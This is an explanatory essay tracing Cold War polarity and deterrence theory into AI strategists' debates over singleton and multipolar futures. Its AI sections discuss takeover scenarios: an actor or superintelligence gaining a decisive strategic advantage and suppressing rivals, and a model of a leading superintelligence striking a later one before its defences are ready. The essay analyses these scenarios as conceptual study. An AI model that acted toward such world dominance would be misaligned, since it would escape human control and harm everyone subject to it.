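# From Cold War polarity theory to singleton and multipolar AI futures

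## What polarity and a singleton are

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the world at a given time. During the Cold War, scholars disagreed about whether a world with two great powers was safer than one with many, and after it ended they turned to the case of a world with only one. AI strategists, who write about how states, companies or humanity should act as advanced artificial intelligence arrives, now have a similar disagreement. Some expect AI to leave a single dominant power, for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name "singleton", while others expect several powers to survive. The two debates share much of their vocabulary, but the shared words are a poor guide to whether the AI debate grew out of the Cold War one, because several of them have changed their meaning.

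### Poles, anarchy and balancing

A pole is a state that no other state clearly outranks and that the rest must take into account. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Europe was multipolar between the defeat of Napoleon and the Crimean War, when Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France were all great powers and met regularly to settle their affairs. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of everyone else. The standard example of unipolarity is the period after the Soviet collapse. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) described it as a "one superpower world" without precedent in the modern era.

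Counting poles takes more judgement than this suggests. Some scholars want a pole to have rough parity with the leading state, but an essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, objects that great powers have never been equal in that sense. Historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as poles because other leading countries had to take them into account in peacetime and could expect a hard fight from them in war. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for most of 1945 to 1949, but the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), does not class the period as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. Scholars still disagree about how many poles there are today.

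In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A government under threat has no police force to call. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), drew the usual conclusion that without such an authority, no state can be certain that a friendly neighbour will stay friendly. States therefore look after themselves, largely by balancing, which means building up their own power or forming alliances to offset a stronger state. How they balance depends on the number of poles. With three or more great powers, Waltz observed, states depend on allies as well as on their own efforts, and they have to guess how strong each coalition is and whether it will hold. A superpower in a bipolar world has no ally of its own size to recruit, so it mostly arms itself. Cold War theorists argued at length over whether this made a world with two great powers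 safer than one with many.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, had built these ideas into neorealism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain the main patterns of world politics. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) describes the structure of a political system by whether its members stand under a common authority (hierarchy) or not (anarchy), whether they perform different functions, and how much capability each has. Polarity concerns only capability, so the world can go from five great powers to two, or from two to one, without becoming any less anarchic. In his 2000 article, Waltz distinguished changes *in* the system from changes *of* the system. Nuclear weapons and the end of bipolarity were very large changes in the system, but states still had to provide for their own security afterwards. He thought that after a change of the system, "international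 politics" would no longer be the right name for what went on in it.

### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. Under Bostrom's definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The short note draws on writers about nanotechnology and was printed in a philosophy journal in 2006.

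Under this definition, a singleton can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that it enforces itself. For example, a code might tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, the rest benefit from joining, and eventually everyone coordinates without a ruler.

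A singleton also does not have to be uniform inside. It might contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might operate so unobtrusively that its inhabitants hardly notice it. Whether a world is a singleton depends on how many agencies there are at the top level, and counting the visible actors would not establish that number.

For these reasons Bostrom calls the concept much broader than world government. It is also stricter in one respect, since a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, because it would not control them. In his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

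### Why a sole superpower is not a singleton

Even a unipolar power can be some way from a singleton, as the United States was after the Cold War. By Monteiro's figures, its defence spending was close to half of the world total, and its military research budget alone was equal to 80 per cent of China's entire defence spending. Yet it had neither of the powers that Bostrom attributes to a singleton. It could not prevent every threat to its supremacy, because even North Korea could deter it. Monteiro lists eight other nuclear-armed states, including North Korea and Pakistan, and credits each with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the United States. It also lacked the second power, control over matters such as taxation and territory throughout the world, since it does not set French taxes or decide where the border between India and Pakistan runs.

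Limits of this kind are part of what unipolarity means. In Monteiro's account, a unipolar system consists of separate states, is anarchical, and has only one great power. It is anarchical because the leader's advantage is incomplete. Other states keep real freedom of action, above all on matters they care about more than the leader does. If the leader became powerful enough to control the external behaviour of every other state, the system would become hierarchical, and Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply to it.

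A singleton lies beyond that line, and probably further beyond it than Monteiro's hierarchical system, whose leader controls only how other states behave abroad, because a singleton must also be able to deal with internal threats. In Waltz's terms, unipolarity is one possible distribution of capability under anarchy, whereas a singleton ends anarchy. The self-enforcing moral code is harder to classify. If all states followed such a code, they would still have no government above them, so on a literal reading anarchy would continue. But they would no longer need to guard against one another, and for Waltz that need was why anarchy mattered.

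A sole superpower can also lose its place as rivals grow. On Monteiro's definition, the system stops being unipolar as soon as one of them begins to compete. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* uses neorealism to study such a change. A singleton could not lose its place this way while it kept its powers, because one of them is the ability to stop a competitor from rising.

The word "stability" obscures the difference. In 1964, as Monteiro recounts, Waltz counted a system as stable if it lasted and adjusted peacefully. By 1979 he had dropped peace and kept durability, and in 1993 he called the earlier mixture of the two a mistake. William Wohlforth, writing on unipolarity in 1999, put peace back in. Given this record, Monteiro stopped using the word. Bostrom uses it to mean permanence. A singleton "might be perpetually stable", he wrote, if surveillance, mind control and other security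 technologies allowed it to stop internal challengers from emerging. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the possible outcomes of a rapid rise in AI capability, makes the stronger claim that a singleton, once achieved, is "overwhelmingly likely to be a stable outcome". Neither claim concerns whether great powers fight each other, since under a singleton there would be no great powers in Waltz's sense.

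### How "multipolar" came to cover two powers

AI strategists usually place the idea of a decisive strategic advantage between a sole superpower and a singleton. Such an advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by an opponent. The advantage is a means to a singleton, but no singleton would follow if its holder declined to use it.

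Much of the AI literature divides possible futures by whether anyone gains and uses a decisive advantage, and calls every other outcome "multipolar". Raemon and Dakara's AI Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Multipolar Scenarios* (2024), defines the term as a scenario in which "no single AI or agent takes over the world". *Paths to singleton* allows two outcomes, a singleton or a stable multipolar world. In *Scenarios and branch points*, the multipolar scenario is the one where AI agents stop improving before any of them gains a decisive advantage, perhaps because states have signed a treaty. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes a similar division in religious terms. A two-way division counts a standoff between two powers as "multipolar", which makes it hard even to state the question that occupied Cold War theorists, whether two powers are safer than five.

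A model by two philosophers shows the folding at work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, count superintelligences instead of states. Their basic model compares an AI that arrives first with another that arrives later. The leader needs a time *A* to plan and carry out an attack. The follower starts later by a lag *L* and needs a time *D* to prepare its defence. If both take equally long to develop, the leader wins whenever

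*A* < *L* + *D*,

and the outcome is unipolar. Otherwise the follower's defence is ready in time and both survive. In one of their worked examples the average attack time is 30 units, the lag 15 and the defence time 3, and the leader has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of striking before the defence is up. In another the attack takes 6 units and the lag is 60, and the leader is almost certain to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the case where both survive multipolar. A neorealist who looked at the same two survivors would call them bipolar.

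Whether an outcome is classed as unipolar or multipolar depends as much on what a writer counts as on where the counting stops. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, counts nations, and calls an outcome multipolar if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage and this lasts until at least the end of the century. Its author gives such outcomes a probability of about 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for unipolar outcomes and 58 per cent for an existential catastrophe. The 25 per cent covers very different worlds. In one, leading nations hold each other in check by threatening to sabotage any AI project that pulls ahead. In another, a single nation gains the advantage and gives it up. In a third, the nuclear-armed states pool their work in one datacentre complex and build one superintelligence, which serves all their governments and shapes the rest of history. Kirk-Giannini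 and Goldstein would count that last world as unipolar because it contains one superintelligence, and it also looks very much like a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

The meaning of "unipolar" has also changed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "unipolar scenario" for a single agent coming to dominate the world. That is close to a singleton and well beyond anything Monteiro would call unipolar. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses the word for centralised AI development in general, including a government nationalising its AI companies. If two rival governments both did that, the result would be bipolar in the older usage.

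Even "singleton" is now used loosely. Zweibelson (2023), writing in an American military journal, considers a war between those who have a functioning singleton and those who are trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, a power whose rivals could fight such a war against it would not yet be a singleton. It is safer to use "bipolar" for two powers, "multipolar" for three or more, and "no singleton" when a writer means only that no singleton exists.

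### Three grades of evidence for influence

Because the meanings of these terms are so unsettled, a claim that Cold War theory influenced an AI strategist needs stronger evidence than the strategist's use of a familiar term. The evidence comes in three grades.

Citation is the strongest evidence of influence because a reader can check both the reference and how the text uses the earlier work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the first actor to build a superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programmes and so make its dominance permanent. A footnote there cites Bostrom's note and gives a shortened version of his definition of a singleton. This documents Bostrom's influence on the paper but not Waltz's, because each link in a chain of influence needs its own evidence.

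An explicit analogy is weaker evidence. The author points to international relations or the Cold War as a parallel but doesn't name a theorist. For example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans might keep some influence among several superintelligences by joining a coalition, as small states do. The comparison shows that they looked to international relations for the idea, but not which theorists they had read. In the same paper, they cite formal models of conflict by name when explaining their own model, so one paper can provide stronger evidence for some claims than for others.

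Shared vocabulary is the weakest kind of link to polarity theory. Examples are the wiki entry's "multipolar scenario" and a passing remark in Bostrom's note about the danger of creating a singleton by force "in a multipolar world". By 2005 that phrase was common in journalism and diplomacy, and anyone could have picked it up without reading Waltz. The note's reference list has five entries: an earlier paper by Bostrom, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, Robin Hanson's paper on space colonisation, and Robert Wright's book on the growth of social organisation. None of them is a work of neorealism. Neorealism may still have influenced the idea, since a seven-page note leaves out most of what its author has read, but the claim that the singleton descends from polarity theory still needs evidence.

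## 1945–1966: from the American atomic monopoly to mutual deterrence

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, which could destroy a city in a moment. This monopoly did not make the world unipolar, but some well-informed people thought the United States should use the bomb to end international anarchy.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached this idea within days. He was partway through a newspaper article about Hiroshima, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), when he learned that a second bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority that alone could make atomic bombs, with control of all uranium and enough troops to guard it, but he thought this Utopian because neither Washington nor Moscow would pool its weapons. He thought it less attractive but more practical for the Americans to use their "temporary superiority" to force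 disarmament on every country that would not enter a close military alliance with them, though this might require one or two short wars. He expected respect for international justice to stop Washington from trying it, which left him hoping that a single Power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace everywhere.

The American and British lead was temporary because other states could learn to make the bomb. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, estimated that it would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that security would have to come from international agreements against secret research and surprise attack.

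### The Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to reach an international agreement. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal did most of the work. The resulting *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the authority would carry out research and be the sole owner of the technology. Sole ownership would make violations easier to spot. Inspectors might struggle to tell whether a national uranium plant was making fuel or bombs, but if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be a violation.

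Oppenheimer and his colleagues counted knowledge as part of the American monopoly, and they recognised that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb programme. The United States could not bring other countries into the plan it had proposed without sharing much of that knowledge, so even failed negotiations might shorten its lead.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the official American version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority but added punishments for violators, which no state could use its Security Council veto to escape. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

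Moscow wanted the opposite order. On 19 June, Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed that states ban the bomb at once and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification. The veto would stay. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and a way to avoid the real issue, inspection. According to newspaper reports in *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past), Gromyko replied in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

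Each government had a reason to fear going first. If the Soviet Union admitted inspectors and stopped its own bomb programme, it would have to trust the Americans to give up their weapons later, when it could no longer threaten to build its own. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it could not know what was happening inside the Soviet Union, a closed country. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two parties fail to agree because at least one cannot bind itself not to exploit a stronger position later. Giving up the veto would have made the problem worse for Moscow, which would have been in the minority in most votes at the United Nations.

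A softer American plan might still have failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, expected Gromyko to fight the veto ban in the Security Council. The plan never came into force.

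### Threats of preventive war

Some people concluded that if Moscow would not agree to international control of atomic weapons, the West should force it to. They were considering preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

Scholars still dispute how far Russell went in advocating war against the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates a call to attack outright from a call to attack only if the Soviet Union refused international control. He also asks whether Russell expected the threat to work, since someone who makes such a threat expecting a refusal is in effect recommending war. On this account, Russell publicly favoured a threat he thought would probably succeed from 1945 to 1947. In a 1947 speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that Moscow would give way if the rest of the world insisted on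 control to the point of war. He added that if Moscow refused, the war might be short, since only one side would have atomic bombs.

Russell's confidence did not last. In March 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he did not think they would yield without war, but he still endorsed the threat. He later said he had forgotten this letter until Marseille published it in 1954.

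Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends Russell on the ground that he made a conditional threat in order to prevent war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty is so unlikely to succeed that the condition hardly matters. Perkins answers that Russell wanted Moscow to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep its socialism. That was still an enormous demand for Stalin's government, and Lackey's argument is stronger, at least for 1948, when Russell himself had come to expect a refusal. Albert Einstein also wanted world government, but he would have invited the Soviets to join and, if they declined, gone ahead without them.

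John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and advised the American government on weapons, was blunter. According to *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States after the war to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. He too thought world government inevitable, but believed it impossible while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. His best-known remark was, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair dates it to 1950, after the first Soviet test, when von Neumann was proposing to strike a rival with only a handful of bombs before it had many, rather than to exploit a monopoly.

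### Why the monopoly did not become world control

Both men assumed that the United States could win quickly. The size of its arsenal, then secret, makes that doubtful. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives a total of 13 atomic weapons in 1947, while Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 32. The table below compares the official totals with this higher series and the Soviet estimates in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which an Indian disarmament coalition posted. The official total for 1965 comes from the Department of Energy's *Stockpile Numbers* (2017).

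| Year | United States, official | United States, higher series | Soviet Union, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 31,982 | 6,129 |

In both series, the arsenal was small for most of the monopoly and became large only as the monopoly was ending. By the official count, the United States had 170 weapons in 1949, 123 of them built that year.

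Even these numbers overstate American nuclear strength. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The Hiroshima bomb had weighed 9,700 pounds, and only a few dozen specially modified B-29 bombers could carry weapons of that size. They would have needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. Mass production of bombs began in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

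With a few dozen bombs, the United States could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not have used them to occupy the Soviet Union, inspect its uranium mines or keep it disarmed. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by marching into Western Europe. American ground forces were too weak to stop it, because the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

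Politics also weighed against preventive war. Perkins cites the Pentagon's secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks as evidence that it favoured such a war, but the evidence is weak because armed forces plan for many wars they do not want. President Truman never delivered the ultimatum Russell had in mind. In April 1950 NSC 68, a policy paper for his National Security Council, rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and partly because atomic strikes alone would probably not make Moscow surrender.

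The monopoly did not make Stalin generally cautious either. He supported the coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June he cut off ground traffic to West Berlin. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, such as an attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that he intended one. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, about a year later than Bush and Conant had predicted.

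### Forces that survive the first blow

With the monopoly gone, American strategists put their effort into preventing a nuclear war between two armed states. The idea was older than the Soviet bomb. *Atomic Power and World Order* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) was already circulating as a draft at Yale in February 1946, and in the book that grew out of it, Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars instead of winning them. Many people later took this to mean that deterrence was automatic, because neither side would dare to use the bomb if both had it.

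Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought this dangerously wrong. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that a state deters attack only if it can strike back after being hit, which is now called a second-strike capability. The number of bombs a state owns in peacetime is a poor measure of this capability. The state must be able to afford to keep its force ready for years. Some of the force must survive the enemy's attack, and leaders must still be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The surviving aircraft or missiles must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its air defences and destroy their targets despite the enemy's shelters.

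Because a force must meet all these requirements, its losses compound. If 70 per cent of a force got past each of five obstacles, only about 17 per cent would do any damage (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An enemy who could increase the losses at one or two obstacles, for instance by catching bombers on the ground, might be tempted to attack even a state with a very large arsenal. Wohlstetter therefore thought deterrence needed "urgent and continuing US effort" (quoted in The Defense Post, 2024).

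### When it pays to strike first

When both sides have vulnerable forces, there is a further danger that each may attack because it fears the other is about to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, began *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether two rational players could get into this position through calculation alone, with each one's fear adding to the other's.

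Suppose, for example, that two states, A and B, keep their nuclear bombers on a few open airfields, and each must decide whether to strike or wait. If both wait, neither suffers any damage. If only one strikes, it destroys most of the other's bombers and suffers 10 units of damage from the rest, while the other suffers 100. If both strike at once, each suffers 60. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

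| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **A strikes** | −10, −100 | −60, −60 |

If A is certain that B will wait, A does best to wait too. Now let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will strike. Waiting gives A an expected result of −100*p*. Striking gives it −60*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is −10 − 50*p*. Striking is better when

−10 − 50*p* > −100*p*, that is, when *p* > 0.2.

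So A attacks once it thinks the chance of a surprise attack by B is above 20 per cent, even though it would much rather have peace. Suppose A puts the chance that B will attack for reasons of its own at 15 per cent, which is below the threshold. But A knows that B faces the same payoffs and is also unsure whether A will attack. If A adds 6 percentage points for the chance that B will strike out of fear, its estimate rises to 21 per cent and it attacks. B can reason in the same way, so two states that both prefer peace end up at war.

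If a first strike disarmed the enemy so thoroughly that the attacker's payoff was +10 instead of −10, and so better than under peace, each side would strike even if it were sure that the other would wait.

If both states move their weapons to submarines that the other cannot find, a first strike no longer reduces the retaliation, so each side loses 100 in any war, whoever starts it. A gets −100 for certain if it strikes and −100*p* if it waits, so waiting is better whenever *p* is below 1. A no longer has a reason to strike first, or to fear that B has one. Strategists came to call this condition, in which neither side gains by shooting first, "stability", a narrower meaning than either Waltz's or Bostrom's.

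Secure forces also give leaders more time to decide. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued that a force able to survive an attack helps its owner deal with false alarms and accidents. A government that would lose its bombers if it waited has to decide within minutes whether the dots on a radar screen are missiles. In the same year, the United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol.

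*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, argued that a treaty limiting each side's missiles can be safer against cheating if it allows more of them, an awkward result for supporters of disarmament. Suppose that a state needs at least 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. To leave fewer than 100 survivors, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. A cheat would therefore have to hide only a few extra missiles under a limit of 200, but more than 400 under a limit of 400 and more than 1,600 under a limit of 800. Arms control could also mean helping an enemy to protect its forces. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay of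 1960 that the journal *Dædalus* reprinted, presented measures against surprise attack as military cooperation with a potential enemy that could improve a country's own defences.

### Threats between secure powers

The submarine example assumes that the victim would retaliate. But once its cities are in ruins, retaliation gains it nothing, so a calm enemy might expect it to hold back. The same problem arises in smaller disputes. An American president could hardly convince an enemy that he would respond to a blocked road to Berlin by starting a war that would destroy the United States.

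Schelling answered that a threat can work without a firm promise to carry it out. A state can make it hard for itself to back down, for example by stationing its own troops in the path of an invasion. It can also keep raising the risk of a war that neither side intends until one of them gives way. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", which works only if there is some danger that events will slip out of control.

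Schelling's *Arms and Influence* extended the argument in 1966. In earlier wars a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the population. Nuclear weapons let it threaten the population directly, and the power to hurt became a means of bargaining. By then both superpowers could make such threats. The United States still had about five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1965, but this lead no longer let it attack safely. Waltz later argued that the same logic could make the spread of nuclear weapons to more states less dangerous than most people feared.

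### Two lessons from the monopoly

Deterrence theory also helps explain why the case for preventive war was wrong, or at least incomplete. During the monopoly the Soviet Union could not launch a nuclear attack, so *p* was zero and the United States had no reason to strike out of fear of an immediate one. Russell and von Neumann were worried about a future war. Let *q* be the probability of such a war, and suppose it would do the United States 100 units of damage. If a war now would do 10 units, a preventive strike reduces the expected damage when *q* is above 10 per cent. If the Soviet army would respond by overrunning Western Europe, raising the damage to 40 units, *q* must be above 40 per cent. This calculation leaves out Soviet deaths, which anyone judging the policy would have to count.

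Later writers, including those who used the monopoly as a precedent for AI, could draw two lessons from these years. One is that a monopoly is a brief chance to impose order, so whoever next gains such a lead should act before losing it. For four years no other state could answer the United States with atomic bombs, yet it did not compel the Soviet Union to accept control, and the arms race that followed produced tens of thousands of warheads. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that pressure would have worked, which even Russell had stopped believing by May 1948.

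The other lesson, which fits the record of 1945–1949 better, is that a monopoly is hard to use. The Americans had too few bombs to be sure of a quick victory, their allies were exposed to the Soviet army, and much of their own public would have found an unprovoked attack abhorrent. But the difficulty depends on the weapons available, because a state with the arsenal of 1960 and no nuclear-armed rival could have done far more than one with 13 bombs and a few dozen aircraft to carry them. How far this lesson applies to a future lead therefore depends on how quickly the leader could turn that lead into usable power, and whether its rivals could hurt it in some other way in the meantime.

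## 1957–1984: whether two great powers are safer than many

By 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union had come through crises over Berlin and Cuba without going to war with each other. One explanation was deterrence, and another was that there were only two great powers. The second explanation went against most earlier thinking about diplomacy. According to Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, one of the most widely accepted ideas in the field was that wars become rarer and less intense as the world moves from two great powers towards many.

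### The case for many powers

The political scientist Morton Kaplan had recently formalized the older view. His *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) contrasted a balance-of-power system, which he thought needed at least five great powers, with bipolar systems, whose two blocs could be loose or tight. The great powers maintain a balance-of-power system by following a few rules. For example, they combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, and they stop fighting before they destroy another great power, since they may need it as an ally later. Two powers cannot follow these rules, because there is no third power of their size to change sides.

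Deutsch and Singer tried to explain why having more great powers should bring peace. They defined stability as the probability that no state becomes dominant, most states survive and no large-scale war occurs, so their definition covered peace as well as durability.

Part of their argument was that in a bipolar world every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on the next. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but had a common enemy in Israel. States outside a quarrel can also help to settle it, as France did in 1968 when it offered Paris as a meeting place for the United States and North Vietnam. But outsiders can make quarrels worse. The Soviet Union, whose communism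 had little appeal in the Arab world, won friends there by arming militant governments against Israel.

The rest of the argument was about attention. Among *n* great powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and if each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets 1/(*n* − 1) of it. The last two columns below illustrate what this could mean for the risk of war.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Pairs × share | Pairs × share² |
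|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.625 |

Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 30 per cent, states in a world of two or three powers would reach it and states in a world of five would not. They applied the same idea to arms races, which the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had modelled as each side arming in response to the other. Suppose a state with a single rival answers every 100 new enemy missiles with 80 of its own. If it gave that rival only a quarter of its attention, it might answer with 20, and the race would soon die down.

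The weakness of this argument is that more powers also mean more pairs that could go to war. If the risk in each pair were proportional to the share of attention one side gave the other, the total risk would rise from 1 with two powers to 2.5 with five. The total falls only if a war needs attention from both sides, so that the risk in each pair depends on the product of their two shares. That is plausible for an arms race but much less so for a surprise attack, which one state can launch alone. States also need not divide their attention equally. A power that gives one rival 70 per cent of its attention and three others 10 per cent each is nearly as preoccupied with that rival as a superpower in a bipolar world would be.

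A system of three great powers is hard to classify as either bipolar or multipolar. Motin (2024) argues that a three-power system probably has its own features, and notes that scholars have largely neglected it because they had no modern example to study. Many now think the United States, China and Russia form such a system.

Deutsch and Singer did not think a system of many powers would last forever. Over time strong states absorb weak ones, as happened in Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to about 10 in 1527. But they thought a tight bipolar system was much less stable in both the short and long run. They hoped a move towards several powers in the 1960s would give humanity time to find a better basis for world order, provided nuclear weapons did not spread too fast.

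### Waltz's case for two

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, reached the opposite conclusion, and he built it into his *Theory of International Politics* in 1979. He agreed that when there are several great powers, each must divide its attention among the others, but he thought this dangerous because a state watching four rivals may overlook or misread the one about to attack.

Waltz argued that a world of two powers has no neglected periphery. Anything that affects one superpower's position anywhere matters to the other, since a loss for one looks like a gain for its rival. He illustrated this with two crises in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could call Czechoslovakia a faraway country about which the British knew nothing. President Truman could not have said the same about Korea in 1950, because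 nobody else would resist a Communist invasion there if the United States did not.

Each of two powers also knows where the danger comes from. Among several powers, each may be unsure who threatens it and may hope somebody else will deal with the problem. An ambitious state can exploit this to press its demands without frightening all its possible opponents into an alliance. Waltz thought German leaders had counted on such disunity before both world wars.

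Waltz's other main point was that a great power that depends on allies may have to follow them into war, whereas a superpower can refuse. In 1914 Germany would have been alone in the middle of Europe if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, so it had to back an Austrian war against Serbia. France and Russia depended on each other in much the same way. In 1956 Britain and France tried to present the United States with a fait accompli by attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. Washington opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so because they needed American protection much more than it needed their armies. Waltz added that continent-sized powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union traded so little with each other that they had fewer occasions to quarrel.

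The characteristic mistake among many powers is therefore miscalculation, in which a state misjudges who will fight or whether a coalition will hold, while between two powers it is overreaction, in which a state treats a minor event as a serious threat. Waltz considered miscalculation worse because it can lead to a war among the great powers, whereas overreaction costs at worst "only money for unnecessary arms and possibly the fighting of limited wars".

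That understates the harm, because the wars in Korea and Vietnam, though limited for the superpowers, killed millions of people, most of them Korean and Vietnamese. An overreaction during a nuclear crisis could also have led to the general war that two powers were supposed to avoid. Waltz's argument is much stronger as a claim about war between great powers than as a claim that a bipolar world is safer for everyone in it.

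Richard Rosecrance, another political scientist, accepted much of Waltz's description but disliked its implications. As Michael Haas summarised his view in *International Subsystems* (1970), in a world without peripheries every event becomes political, crises are frequent and the two sides can never relax. A world of many powers would have fewer arms races but more conflicts, which would be harder to predict. Rosecrance wanted a "bi-multipolar" mixture to combine the advantages of both. He was too gloomy about relations between two powers, since Washington and Moscow reached a détente in the early 1970s while both were still far ahead of everyone else.

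### The statistical tests

As Haas complained in 1970, scholars had hardly tested any of these claims. Singer's Correlates of War Project at Michigan was already compiling records of wars, alliances and national capabilities from 1815 onward, and most later tests drew on them.

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published one of the best-known tests in 1972. They measured how concentrated capability was among the major powers at roughly five-year intervals between 1820 and 1965, using an index that is near zero when the powers are roughly equal and rises with concentration. They then compared the index with the amount of war that followed, measured in nation-months (three states at war for ten months make 30). In the nineteenth century, there was less war when the powers were more equal, as believers in the balance of power expected, but in the twentieth there was less war when capability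 was more concentrated.

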